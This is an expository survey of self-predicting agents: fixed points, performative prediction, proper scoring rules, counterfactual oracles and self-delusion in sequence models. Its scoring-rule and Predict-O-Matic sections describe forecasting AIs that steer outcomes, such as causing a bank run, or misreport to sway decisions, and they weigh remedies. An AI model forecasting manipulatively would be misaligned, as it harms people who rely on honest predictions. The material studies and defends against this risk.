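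Forecasting somebody's beliefs raises another difficulty. In *Man as a Mechanism*, the neuroscientist Donald MacKay (1960) imagines a scientist who can observe everything in a man's brain, calculate what it will do next and write the result on paper. If the paper describes the part that controls the man's metabolism, he can read and believe it without changing anything. If it describes the part that controls his breathing, the excitement of reading may make it slightly wrong, but the scientist can allow for this in advance and write a description that becomes correct once the man has read it.

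When the man believes the scientist's description of his brain, the part of his brain that takes in the description changes. A description that was accurate before he accepted it is therefore out of date afterwards. MacKay calls such a description "logically indeterminate" for the man, although it may be valid for a scientist who keeps it to himself.

The scientist might instead describe the brain as it will be once the man believes the description. If the scientist finds such a description, it will be correct as long as the man believes it. If the man doesn't believe it, his brain will not be in the described state, so he will not be mistaken in rejecting it. A forecast can therefore be self-consistent without giving the person it describes a compelling reason to accept it. In the same way, an agent that predicts itself may find more than one consistent set of beliefs about itself, and which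 one is correct will depend only on which one it accepts.

MacKay also concludes that the scientist's forecast is not "the truth", because he defines the truth as something that anyone would be right to believe. Rummens and Cuypers reject this definition. An event may depend on whether somebody has heard a forecast of it, so a forecast can be true even though it would have been false if its subject had believed it. MacKay's argument is more convincing about what the agent can use than about what is true.

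### Whether an agent can contain itself

None of these cases depends on the agent's size, but Demski and Garrabrant's argument does. An agent inside the world is smaller than the world, so it cannot store a complete model of it. A complete model would also have to include the agent, which MIRI says "can't fit inside its own head."

A counting argument supports a version of this for a finite memory. Suppose the robot has 1,000 bits of memory and uses 600 of them as a model of its current state. The model can take 2^600 values, but the whole memory can be in 2^1000 states, so each value must represent 2^400 states on average, and the model cannot distinguish them all. It could still be exact if the robot only entered a small selection of those states.

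A description of the program is a different matter, because a program can contain its own source code in full. Programmers call a program that prints its own code a quine, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. It seems that the code would have to contain a copy of itself, which would contain another copy, and so on. A quine avoids this by using the same piece of text twice, once as an instruction and once as data. An English version is:

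Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows the instruction produces exactly the line above. The quoted part contains only the text the instruction needs to rebuild the line, not a copy of the whole line. In 1938, Stephen Kleene proved a theorem that extends this idea beyond printing, showing that any program can obtain its own source code and calculate with it. Demski and Garrabrant use quines in this way to let an agent's program and the program of its universe refer to each other.

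Size alone therefore doesn't prevent an agent from describing itself. But the source code leaves out the contents of memory, which in a learning agent include almost everything it has learned. The code that defines a neural network and its learning rule may be short, while the network's behaviour depends on millions of learned numbers. The agent could recompute these numbers from its code and complete history, but that takes time. It could also examine a copy of its memory, but by the time it finishes, the original may have changed.

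Running a full copy of the agent on a second computer would avoid the memory limit, but the regress would remain if the agent had to wait for the copy's answer, because an exact copy would have to wait for a copy of its own. A copy that ran without waiting would be a model of a slightly different agent.

An agent can also have its own code without knowing what the code will output. MIRI makes the same distinction for the world as a whole, since an agent might know the true laws of physics and the initial conditions but be able to work out their consequences only very roughly. A rough answer is not enough for a Bayesian learner, which must calculate what a hypothesis predicted before reweighting it. Researchers use the term "logical uncertainty" for doubt about the result of a calculation that one can already state exactly.

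### Too complex for its own hypotheses

Vanessa Kosoy, who researches the theory of learning agents, gave a related argument in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. She argued that an agent has to work with all of its hypotheses, so it is computationally more complex than any one of them and can't itself be one of them.

Suppose the agent's hypotheses are all the 20-bit programs, and it runs each for 1,000 steps to make a prediction. There are about a million of these programs, so the agent needs about a billion steps per prediction. A hypothesis that predicted the agent by running it would need at least as many, but the agent stops every hypothesis after 1,000. Raising the limit to a billion steps doesn't solve this, because the agent would then need about 10^15.

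The calculation excludes only hypotheses that predict the agent by repeating its work. If a billion steps of planning always end in a left turn, "it turns left" is a perfect prediction that takes one step. An agent that plans at length but behaves simply may therefore have a grain of truth about its own actions. This is less likely for an agent whose behaviour depends on the details of its planning.

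For some agents, no shortcut exists. Suppose an agent has two actions and keeps a numbered list of hypotheses, each of which predicts its action at every step. At each step n, the agent does the opposite of what hypothesis n predicts for that step. Every hypothesis is then wrong at least once, so none correctly describes the agent. This agent is like the earlier contrary agent, but it contradicts every hypothesis in its class instead of a single forecast. The example proves that an agent can fall outside its own hypothesis class, but it doesn't show that every agent must, because an ordinary planner doesn't try to contradict its hypotheses.

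An agent outside its class loses the ln(1/w) guarantee for predictions of itself. It keeps only the relative guarantee, so how much this matters depends on how accurate the best simple description of the agent is.

Kosoy also argues that an agent cannot fully predict an environment containing something that can predict the agent, since doing so would recreate the same paradox. A world of other capable predictors may thus be as hard for the agent to model as the agent itself. She proposes using hypotheses that specify some features of the world and leave the rest open, in a framework called infra-Bayesianism. Others have used randomised answers to questions about programs to build hypothesis classes that contain the agent.

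### Answering only the questions that matter

An agent with a compact description of itself can answer a question about its behavior by evaluating only the parts of the description that the question requires. Programmers call this lazy evaluation. Suppose the delivery robot's program contains the rule "if the battery is below 10%, go to the charger", and that this rule overrides all planning. The robot can then predict what it will do with a low battery by reading that one line, without simulating its planner or the planner's simulation of itself.

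The same method fails if the robot tries to work out which way it will turn at the present junction and its planner starts with the same question. Each run of the planner then starts another, so the evaluation never ends. There is also no general way to recognise all such questions in advance. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly decide, for every program and input, whether the run will end. The robot can set a time limit and then follow a default rule, but this leaves the question unanswered, and the default may be a poor choice.

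Correctly predicting its own action can also make it harder for an agent to choose. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent certain that it will take one action gives every other action a probability of zero. If it then tries to calculate the expected reward of one of those other actions, the ordinary formula for conditional probability requires it to divide zero by zero. A planner that supplies candidate actions from outside the model, as MuZero's does, avoids this problem.

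### How far a coarse self-model goes

People can predict a conversation without simulating their brains. They imagine roughly what they would say, or what any reasonable person would say, and this often works. An agent could likewise use a self-model that leaves out most of its own calculation, including the self-model itself. This would avoid both the regress and the need for more memory.

Suppose the delivery robot has taken the short corridor on 180 of the last 200 mornings. The simplest self-model assigns a probability of 0.9 to the robot taking it again. Computing this estimate takes one division, and in an unchanged building it may be accurate enough for the robot to tell the other robots which corridor to leave free.

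But the robot keeps learning. With the rewards in the earlier example, the short corridor is the better choice only if the probability that it is clear is above 2/3. If the robot's estimate of that probability falls from 0.7 to 0.6 after several blocked mornings, its planner switches completely to the long corridor. The change in the world model has altered the policy, but the simple self-model still predicts the short corridor on about nine mornings in ten, because the record of past choices does not yet reflect the new policy.

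A better coarse model could keep the threshold of 2/3 and apply it to the robot's current estimate. It would predict the switch at once and still be much smaller than the planner. Such a rule was easy to find here because the robot compares only two routes. In a large planning problem, the agent may not know which details it can safely omit until it has done the calculation that the coarse model was supposed to replace. It must therefore also estimate how far to trust the model in each situation, which is again a judgement under logical uncertainty.

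A coarse model doesn't help with the contrary agent either. That robot responds only to whether the forecast is "left" or "right", so it makes no difference whether a detailed simulation or a rough guess produced it. Coarse self-models make self-prediction feasible with limited computation when a correct forecast exists, and they work best when the agent's choices are regular and don't depend closely on the forecast.

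## A forecaster whose forecasts change the outcome

The contrary robot defeats any forecaster that has to answer "left" or "right", but a forecaster that can publish a probability can often find one that is still correct after everyone has reacted to it.

Suppose the delivery robot tells the other robots in its building how likely a queue at the chargers is at noon. When the forecast is high, more robots go there early, so a queue becomes more likely. Let p be the published probability and g(p) the true probability once the others have reacted, with

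g(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p.

If the robot publishes 0.9, the true probability is 0.65, so the forecast is too high. If it publishes 0, the true probability is 0.2, so the forecast is too low. A forecast p is correct only if p = g(p), where g(p) is the true probability once p is published, and the only solution is 0.4. A world model doesn't have this problem as long as nothing reacts to its predictions.

The robot can find the fixed point without knowing g. It publishes the same forecast for many days, counts how often a queue forms, then publishes that frequency as its next forecast. Starting from 0.9, this retraining gives forecasts of 0.65, 0.525, 0.4625 and so on towards 0.4. Each round halves the remaining distance because g has a slope of 0.5, so seven rounds bring the forecast within 0.004 of the fixed point. With a slope of 0.9, the same improvement would take about 46 rounds. *Conformal Prediction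 at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) notes that retraining generally slows in this way as a model's influence approaches the limit for convergence.

Some forecasts are self-defeating. If the robot warns of congestion in the short corridor, the others avoid it. With g(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p, the only correct forecast is 0.6. Retraining from 0.9 gives 0.45, then 0.675, then 0.5625, getting closer to 0.6 from alternating sides. With the stronger reaction g(p) = 1 − p, a forecast of 0.5 is correct, but retraining from 0.9 alternates between 0.1 and 0.9 forever.

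### No correct forecast, or several

Now suppose all the other robots follow the same rule: they use the corridor if the forecast probability of congestion is below 0.5, and otherwise avoid it. The true probability is then 0.9 for any forecast below 0.5 and 0.1 for any other forecast, so no forecast is correct. If the robots instead switched at slightly different thresholds, so that g fell steadily from 0.9 to 0.1 as p rose from 0.45 to 0.55, a forecast of 0.5 would be correct. Retraining would still miss it, because a forecast of 0.49 would be updated to 0.58, then to 0.1, then to 0.9.

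Such jumps occur in practice wherever people act on a cutoff. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of schools that offer extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. In data from Wisconsin, the actual graduation rate jumps at the cutoff.

A response can also have several correct forecasts. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI forecasts a bank run, and readers who withdraw their money if the forecast is high. The probability of a run is

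g(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9),

so 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all correct. Retraining from 0.5 drifts down to 0.1, while retraining from 0.7 climbs to 0.9. The bank's customers would much prefer 0.1, but accuracy gives the newspaper no reason to choose it. Even the expected squared error is the same for 0.1 and 0.9, at 0.09. When an agent forecasts its own action, g describes how its own planner reacts, and choosing among the correct forecasts becomes a way to act.

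### The fixed-point argument of 1954

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that people's reactions make correct public forecasts of economic events impossible. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani (in *The Predictability of Social Events*) and Herbert Simon replied with a fixed-point theorem.

Suppose that announcing a forecast p for an event makes its true probability g(p). If g is continuous, at least one forecast is correct. Since g(p) always lies between 0 and 1, g(p) − p is at least zero when p = 0 and at most zero when p = 1, so it must equal zero for some p from 0 to 1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this result to forecasts of many quantities at once.

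Critics of Simon's version, which concerned elections, objected to its continuous variables, because votes come in whole numbers and the response to a forecast therefore moves in steps. But with many voters who react independently, the steps are small and a nearly correct forecast still exists. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) raised a more serious problem. In his model of trade under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved.

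The theorem also gives no method for finding the forecast. For a single probability, the robot could publish 0.5, then raise the forecast if the event turned out more common than predicted or lower it if the event was rarer, halving the range each time. Ten rounds would locate a correct forecast to within 0.001. This method doesn't work for forecasts with many components.

### Stable and optimal models

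In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues extended the idea to any model that influences the data it is later trained on. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Let θ be the model's adjustable numbers, D(θ) the distribution of data that results from using the model, and ℓ(z; θ) the model's loss on a data point z.

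The response is ε-sensitive if changing θ by some amount shifts the distribution by at most ε times that amount. Perdomo and colleagues measure the shift by the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. In the charger example, θ is the forecast p. Raising it by 0.1 moves 0.05 of the probability from "no queue" to "queue", so ε is 0.5.

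A model θ* is performatively stable if

θ* minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)] over θ, with z drawn from D(θ*).

It is performatively optimal if

θ* minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)] over θ, with z drawn from D(θ).

The test for stability compares all models on the data that θ* produced, so there is no reason to retrain a stable model. The test for optimality compares each model on the data that it would itself produce, so a model can also do well by making the data easier to predict.

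Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a unique stable model if

ε < γ/β,

where γ is the least curvature of the loss and β limits how fast its slope changes as the model or the data change. Each round multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. For the squared error of a single forecast, γ and β are both 2, so retraining converges if ε is below 1, as in the charger example.

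If any of the assumptions fails, retraining may not converge. Suppose the loss is yθ, which has no curvature in θ, where θ lies between −1 and 1 and the outcome y equals εθ. The stable model is θ = 0. But if θ starts above zero, y is positive, so retraining minimizes the loss by setting θ to −1. That makes y negative, so the next round sets θ to 1. The model then alternates between −1 and 1, however small ε is.

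Under squared error, the stable forecast for the chargers is 0.4. To find the optimal one, include the forecast's effect on the outcome:

expected squared error = g(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − g(p))p² = 0.2 + 0.1p.

The average squared error is lowest at p = 0, where it is 0.2, compared with 0.24 at the correct forecast. The optimal forecast is wrong, because a queue forms on 20% of the days for which the robot rules one out. Perdomo and colleagues also give an upper limit on the distance between stable and optimal models. In this example the limit equals ε, or 0.5, and the actual distance is 0.4. The stable and optimal models are close when forecasts have little influence.

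### Strong influence and random forecasts

Recent work has looked for guarantees that hold even when outcomes respond strongly or discontinuously to forecasts. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) shows that retraining on older data as well as the latest batch can reach a stable model in a broader class of problems. For example, when g(p) = 1 − p, forecasts of 0.9 and 0.1 produce frequencies of 0.1 and 0.9, and averaging the two batches immediately gives the stable forecast, 0.5.

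The forecaster can also randomise. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo proved in 2025 that it is always possible to predict social events accurately and efficiently, however the predictions influence the data. The accuracy is an average over many forecasts, so this result doesn't contradict the example of the corridor that has no correct forecast.

Farina and Perdomo obtain a similar result for models that influence any part of the data. They use a "no-regret" algorithm, whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight for every sequence of data. This guarantee holds even if each data point depends on the model just chosen. Picking at random from the models the algorithm has used is therefore nearly stable, however the data respond to the models. If one such algorithm makes 1,000 forecasts under squared error, their bound implies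 that no fixed forecast would have had an expected loss more than about 0.008 lower on the same data.

In the corridor example, the robot could publish the average of all past outcomes. This average rises after forecasts below 0.5 and falls after forecasts of 0.5 or more, so it settles near 0.5, and congestion occurs on about half of the days. No fixed forecast does better on those days. Yet the true probability on each day is either 0.9 or 0.1, so anyone who knew how the other robots react could predict much better. The random mixture ends the cycle of retraining, but no single forecast is correct.

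Finding a single stable model is harder. Farina and Perdomo report a 2026 proof by Anagnostides and colleagues that this problem is PPAD-complete when εβ/γ is above 1, even with a smooth response. PPAD-complete problems always have a solution, but nobody knows a fast general method for finding one. The 2026 survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* also gives no guarantee for ordinary retraining outside the original assumptions.

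Language models can enter a similar loop when they train on text that earlier models wrote. They can gradually lose the variety of the original text, a problem known as "model collapse". *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) connects its results on language-model retraining to the theory of stable models.

### Rewards for accuracy

Forecasters often receive a score that depends on their forecast and the outcome. A scoring rule is "proper" if reporting one's true belief gives the best expected score. Squared error, also known as the Brier score, has this property when the forecast has no effect. If the true probability is q, the expected error is

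(p − q)² + q(1 − q),

and the forecaster controls only the first part, which is zero at p = q. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) observes that most work on scoring rules assumes that forecasts have no influence, an assumption that John McCarthy stated explicitly in 1956.

When the forecast affects the outcome, g(p) replaces q and the forecaster controls both parts. For the chargers, moving from 0.4 to 0 adds 0.04 to the first part but reduces the second from 0.24 to 0.16. A small move away from a correct forecast adds only the square of the resulting error, while the gain from a more predictable outcome is roughly proportional to the move. A slightly wrong forecast can therefore score better than a correct one unless the correct forecast is exactly 1/2 or the response is flat there.

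Oesterheld and colleagues prove a general version of this for smooth proper scoring rules. For a smooth response drawn at random from a broad class, the probability that a correct forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is also the best-scoring one is zero. They also simulated random linear responses with five possible outcomes. In the 948 completed runs, the best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 from the true distribution and 0.15 from the fixed point, in straight-line distance between lists of probabilities.

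In the bank example, the best-scoring forecast under squared error is that a run is certain. Publishing it makes the probability of a run 94.6%, so the expected error is 0.054, compared with 0.09 for either correct forecast, 0.1 or 0.9. An AI that optimized only for its score would therefore have a reason to cause the run.

### Whether training would produce such a forecaster

Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) made this worry familiar to AI safety researchers. The story is about a general-purpose prediction machine trained to minimise its errors, and whether it would start to steer events through its predictions, which depends largely on how training assigns credit.

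Ordinary training compares forecasts with recorded outcomes and treats those outcomes as fixed. In the charger example, the slope of the squared error is then 2(p − g(p)), or p − 0.4, so training pushes the forecast towards 0.4. If training also accounts for the forecast's influence on the outcome, the expected squared error is 0.2 + 0.1p. Its slope is always 0.1, so training pushes the forecast down to 0. A company that tried many versions of the machine and kept those with the best records would also push forecasts towards 0, even if it trained each version in the ordinary way.

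Oesterheld and colleagues show that several methods that hold the outcome fixed during each update lead to correct forecasts under suitable conditions. Holding the outcome fixed removes the reward for steering it, but the forecast still influences events. If more than one forecast would be correct, the starting point and other chance details of training determine which one the forecaster reaches.

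A Bayesian forecaster can also become locked into a self-fulfilling forecast by chance. Suppose the newspaper's AI gives equal weight to the hypotheses that a run has a probability of 0.1 and that it has a probability of 0.9. It picks one at random according to their weights and publishes that forecast. If it picks 0.9, a run probably follows, which raises that hypothesis's weight to 0.9 and makes the AI more likely to pick it again. If it had picked 0.1 first, that hypothesis would probably have gained weight in the same way.

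*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) proposes a test for this kind of bias. Researchers would tell a model that they will try to do whatever it predicts, then ask it which experiment they will run next and what the result will be. If the model tended to predict simple experiments, that would suggest it favours answers it can easily make true.

### Proposed remedies

One remedy is to change the scoring rule. For events with two outcomes and a known limit on the slope of g, Oesterheld and colleagues construct proper rules that keep the best-scoring forecast as close to the truth as desired. But these rules penalize the same error far more at some probabilities than at others. If the slope is at most 0.5 and the error must stay below 0.01, a small misreport under their exponential rule lowers the expected score about 4,000 times as much near 2/3 as near 1/2. They prove that every rule with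 such a guarantee has a similar imbalance, and that with three or more outcomes no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

These rules also favour some correct forecasts over others. In the bank example, an exponential rule that rewards high forecasts would lead the AI to announce a probability of about 0.9, and the mirror-image rule, which rewards low forecasts, would lead it to announce about 0.1. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) found a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation, but in a specific model of influence that also includes audits.

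Another remedy is to score only forecasts that nobody reads. Armstrong and O'Rorke's *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) describes a "counterfactual oracle", a question-answering system in which a random mechanism sometimes erases the answer before anyone reads it. Its designers train it only on the erased answers. As *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) explains, the oracle can then influence the world only when it has nothing to gain by it.

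Publishing a forecast can make it wrong. In an experiment with 26 fictional companies, Armstrong and O'Rorke's oracle predicted each company's profit. Publishing the prediction changed the profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the prediction. If a company would have earned 100 without publication and the oracle predicts 100, publication raises the profit to 130. A forecast of 175 would come true once published.

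*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) objects that anyone who reads a counterfactual answer knows its premise is false. The objection is serious for an agent that plans around its own forecasts, because the answer describes what the agent would do without them. It matters less for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want to use the predictions to keep them from coming true, so the risk in a world where nobody reads the warning may be what they need to know.

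Forecasters can also give conditional forecasts, such as the chance of a queue if five robots go to the chargers and the chance if ten do. These forecasts can remain correct if they affect only how many robots go. However, only the forecast whose condition occurs can be checked against the outcome. Research on decision markets, which Oesterheld and colleagues review, shows that a forecaster may therefore misreport to influence the decision. Making some decisions at random can restore the incentive to report honestly, but it sometimes means choosing a worse option.

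Heitzig's own proposal is for the oracle to report a set of probabilities. The designer fixes the rule for selecting the set in advance, so the oracle cannot choose among correct answers to favour, say, a more predictable world. The rule selects the smallest set that exactly matches the probabilities that could result if readers adopted any part of the set or received no answer. A version restricted to intervals is easy to calculate if the response is continuous and never decreases, and if announcing a range has no more extreme effect than announcing some value within it. The interval then runs from the probability without a forecast to the fixed point that retraining would reach from there. If a queue had a probability of 0.3 without any forecast, the robot would report the interval from 0.3 to 0.4.

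The answer is less satisfactory when there are several fixed points. Heitzig considers a startup whose chance of success is 0.4 without a forecast. Forecasts of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each be correct if published. The smallest set contains 0.1 but leaves out 0.8 and 0.9, because reactions starting from 0.4 push the chance down. A variant that must include all three covers everything from 0.1 to 0.9, which is of little use to the founder. Both versions also require the oracle to estimate how people would react to answers it has never given, and only the answer it publishes is tested against an outcome.

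## Sequence models that treat their own actions as data

The simplest way for a learner to include itself in its model is to train one predictor on the whole history, with actions and percepts as symbols in a single sequence. This predictor assigns probabilities to the next action as well as the next percept, whereas the world models of the planners described earlier take each action as given. To act, the learner can sample an action from the prediction, add it to the history and continue.

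Language models generate text this way, one word or part of a word at a time. The method is also attractive for robots, because a predictor trained on records of skilled people could imitate them without anyone defining a reward. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains why the method can fail even when the predictor has learned the records perfectly.

### The prize and the frog

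In one example, a prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and the other box contains a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. The predictor learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records don't show what the expert knew beforehand. It predicts the expert's choice as well as anyone could, giving each box a probability of 1/2. Once the expert opens the left box, the predictor is certain that the prize will appear.

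Now the model has to choose a box itself. It samples from its prediction and happens to pick the left one. If it then treats this choice like one of the expert's, Bayes' rule gives

P(prize on the left | left chosen) = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) = 1.

The model's belief has jumped from 0.5 to 1 before it has opened a box, and if it had picked the right-hand box, it would have become just as certain about that one. Ortega and colleagues call this error self-delusion. The calculation would be correct if the expert had made the choice, because the expert's choice depended on where the prize was. The model chose at random, with equal odds wherever the prize was, so its belief should have stayed at 0.5.

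### Conditioning and intervening

To condition on an action is to keep only the possibilities in which it occurs and rescale their probabilities. To intervene is to set the action from outside, which cuts its link to its usual causes but leaves its effects alone. Researchers on causality write do(a) for an action set in this way. If θ is the hidden fact, a the action and o the percept that follows, the two updates are

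conditioning: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

intervening: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The only difference is the factor P(a | θ), the chance that an expert who knew θ would have chosen a. Intervening drops it, so the model learns nothing from having acted, only from what happens next.

For example, if the model opens the left box and finds the frog, the second formula correctly predicts that the prize is in the right box. The first formula gives zero divided by zero, because no expert ever opened the box with the frog.

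Standard planners need no extra step to treat their actions as interventions. Ortega and colleagues point out that an action in control theory is a label that selects which distribution of percepts applies, not a random variable.

A joint predictor needs extra information to do the same, because the right update depends on what causes what. Suppose a host waits for the player to choose and then puts the prize in the chosen box. The records would look the same, but choosing the left box would cause the host to put the prize there, so a belief of 1 would be correct. The distinction matters only when something is hidden. If the model can see the prize before it chooses, both formulas give the same answer.

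### When failure strengthens a false belief

In the two-box game, opening a box ends the agent's uncertainty. With noisier feedback, a self-delusion can keep growing. Ortega and colleagues modelled a slot machine with five arms, where one arm pays 75% of the time and each of the others pays 25% of the time. The expert knows the best arm and pulls it with probability 0.6, and each of the others with probability 0.1.

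Suppose the model starts with a belief of 0.2 that each arm is the best, then pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. If it treats the pull as an intervention, its belief in arm 3 falls to about 0.08. If it conditions on the pull as evidence, the loss divides the odds of arm 3 against any other arm by three, but the pull multiplies them by six, so its belief in arm 3 rises to 0.33.

Each version ran three times for 20 pulls. In two of the three conditioning runs, the model settled on a wrong arm. In one of those, it pulled the same bad arm 19 times out of 20, although it won only five times. In all three intervention runs, it ended up mostly pulling the best arm. Six short runs are only an illustration, but the arithmetic explains the pattern.

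The version that intervened amounts to a method called Thompson sampling. At each step, it picks one hypothesis at random according to the current weights, acts as the expert would if that hypothesis were true, and then updates the weights using only the result. Under broad conditions, its behaviour converges to the expert's.

### Hidden knowledge in language models

Language models face the same problem, because most text is written by people who know things the text doesn't contain. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". In the training data, people who named a paper's author usually knew who it was. So when the model predicts its next words, it treats its own guess as evidence that Maxwell wrote the paper, and repeats the claim.

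This matters less when the user's words reveal most of the hidden information, because the two updates then nearly agree. Otherwise, the model may base what it treats as true on its own words. Ortega and colleagues add that training the model on its own output would then confirm its errors.

One proposed remedy is counterfactual teaching. At each step of training, the model predicts what an expert who knows the hidden fact would do, then samples an action of its own and carries it out. The expert then shows what they would have done in that situation. Training penalises the model for giving the expert's action a low probability, not for the action it took. Because the histories now contain the model's uninformed actions followed by the expert's informed ones, the model learns how little it can infer about the hidden fact from its own actions.

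This adds to what the model has to learn. In a conversation, either party can produce any word, so the model has to handle each word both as something it observed and as something it did. There are 8 possible histories of three binary symbols, but 64 if each symbol can be either an observation or an action.

The remedy also needs an expert present during training, and recordings can't replace one. If the model opens a different box from the recorded expert, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. Another recording that starts with the model's choice may come from a game in which the prize was somewhere else. More recordings don't solve this, because each one reflects what its expert knew. Ortega and colleagues left this problem open, and solving it requires assumptions about the hidden variable.

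*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) develops one such set of assumptions. It divides the variables hidden from the learner into those the expert could see and those the expert couldn't, which only create misleading correlations. The learner can often infer something about the first kind from the history, and can then imitate the expert with a policy that depends on that history.

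### Training on the model's own attempts

Douglas and colleagues call the same error "auto-suggestive delusion" and study a remedy that needs no expert. The model acts, records what happened and trains on the record. In the two-box game, the prize appears in only half of these records, so the model learns to predict it with probability 0.5.

They tested this with a simulated padlock that has 15 switches. The correct settings of the first ten never change, but those of the last five vary from game to game. A small model first learned from experts who knew the whole code and never needed a second try. It could learn the first ten settings but not the last five, and after it flipped a switch, it predicted that the switch was now right. They measured delusion as the relative entropy between the true chance that the lock would open and the model's prediction. Training on the model's own games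 reduced this from 1.39 to 0.18.

The model's success rate rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%. Correcting the model's beliefs about its actions didn't by itself teach it to search for the code. The expert records still helped, since a model trained only on random play opened the lock in about 0.05% of games.

### Expecting to act like somebody else

Douglas and colleagues found a second error, which they call predictor-policy incoherence. It concerns future actions instead of past ones, and it can appear when a designer turns a predictor into an agent by conditioning on success, that is, by asking which action is likely given that the game ends in a win.

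In their example, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. The best strategy is to play three diamonds, which always wins. Any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and every other sequence loses.

A predictor trained on random players gives a diamond at the start only a 1/4 chance of leading to a win, because most of those players don't keep choosing diamonds in the later rounds. It gives a heart a 1/2 chance. Only 1/3 of the winners therefore started with a diamond, and an agent that chooses its actions by conditioning this predictor on success does so equally often. Yet the agent would win every time it started with a diamond, because conditioning on success would make it choose diamonds in the later rounds too. Its forecast is accurate for the players in its training data but wrong for itself, because its self-model is in effect a model of those players.

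Training on its own games corrects this too. After the first round, the agent follows a diamond with two more, so a diamond now always wins. Each further round of conditioning on success doubles the odds of starting with a diamond, so the probability rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5. Douglas and colleagues prove that in any finite game with a win-or-lose reward, this process converges to an optimal policy, provided the starting policy gives every action some probability.

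*Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (Karwowski and Douglas, 2025) proves that no round of this process lowers the expected return. It also redefines incoherence to separate it more clearly from poor play. Under this definition, a coherent agent chooses actions according to their chances of success if it makes the later choices itself, though it may still choose badly.

When actions have predictable results, the paper shows that retraining has the same effect as making the original predictor more selective. In the card game, three rounds give the same policy as conditioning the original predictor on the same sequence of actions winning three times in a row. A designer can therefore achieve coherence either through training or through extra computation at every decision, for example by generating many attempts and keeping the best.

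The experimental evidence is weaker than the theory. Douglas and colleagues trained a model on all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, then conditioned it on winning. Two rounds of training on its own games against a random opponent raised its average score when it moved first from 0.71 to 0.83, where a draw counts as half a win. But their measure of incoherence fell from 4.48 to 4.05, then rose to 4.63. The theorem guarantees only that incoherence disappears in the limit, so this result is consistent with it but doesn't demonstrate the mechanism. In 140 small random environments, Karwowski and Douglas found that return and coherence rose together over four rounds, with an average correlation of 0.98. They haven't tested larger models.

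Conditioning on success can also favor actions that succeeded only by luck. In the earlier two-corridor example, the delivery robot earns 10 points only when it takes the short corridor and finds it clear. A predictor conditioned on 10 points will therefore always output "took the short corridor", even if that corridor is clear only one day in ten. The designer chose the 10-point target, but conditioning treats it as evidence that the corridor is clear.

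### Recent language models

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 examine how language models respond to their own earlier output. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each paired with a number. At every turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers then edited the history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong.

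The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, even though each turn was scored only on whether the model added the latest number correctly. Larger models handled a long history better, but not errors in it, and the effect persisted in models with more than 200 billion parameters. Asking the models to check their answers didn't fully remove it. Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering didn't show the effect, perhaps because their reasoning didn't refer back to earlier answers.

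This is closer to incoherence than to self-delusion. Nothing is hidden from the model, since the list of numbers stays in its context throughout, but the models behaved as if their past errors showed what kind of author they were, and so kept making errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training with rewards may weaken this tendency by making a model aim for success instead of a likely continuation.

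Two studies of confidence come closer to the two-box case. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models became more confident in an answer when they could see that they had given it earlier, although they had learned nothing new. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that all the models tested were more confident in an answer, and less well calibrated, when it was presented as their own than when the same answer was presented by the user. The proposed remedy is to show the model its answer as part of the user's message.

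Both results fit the theory, because a model's own answer adds no evidence about the world beyond what the model used to produce it. But unlike the padlock experiment, neither experiment controlled what the writers of the training data knew, so the extra confidence may have other causes.

### AIXI as a joint predictor

The models discussed so far were trained on other agents' behaviour. One might expect an ideal learner with an enormous hypothesis class to work out how its own actions arise. Wyeth and Hutter looked into this because they could find no solid formal proof of the common claim among researchers that AIXI fails once it is part of its world.

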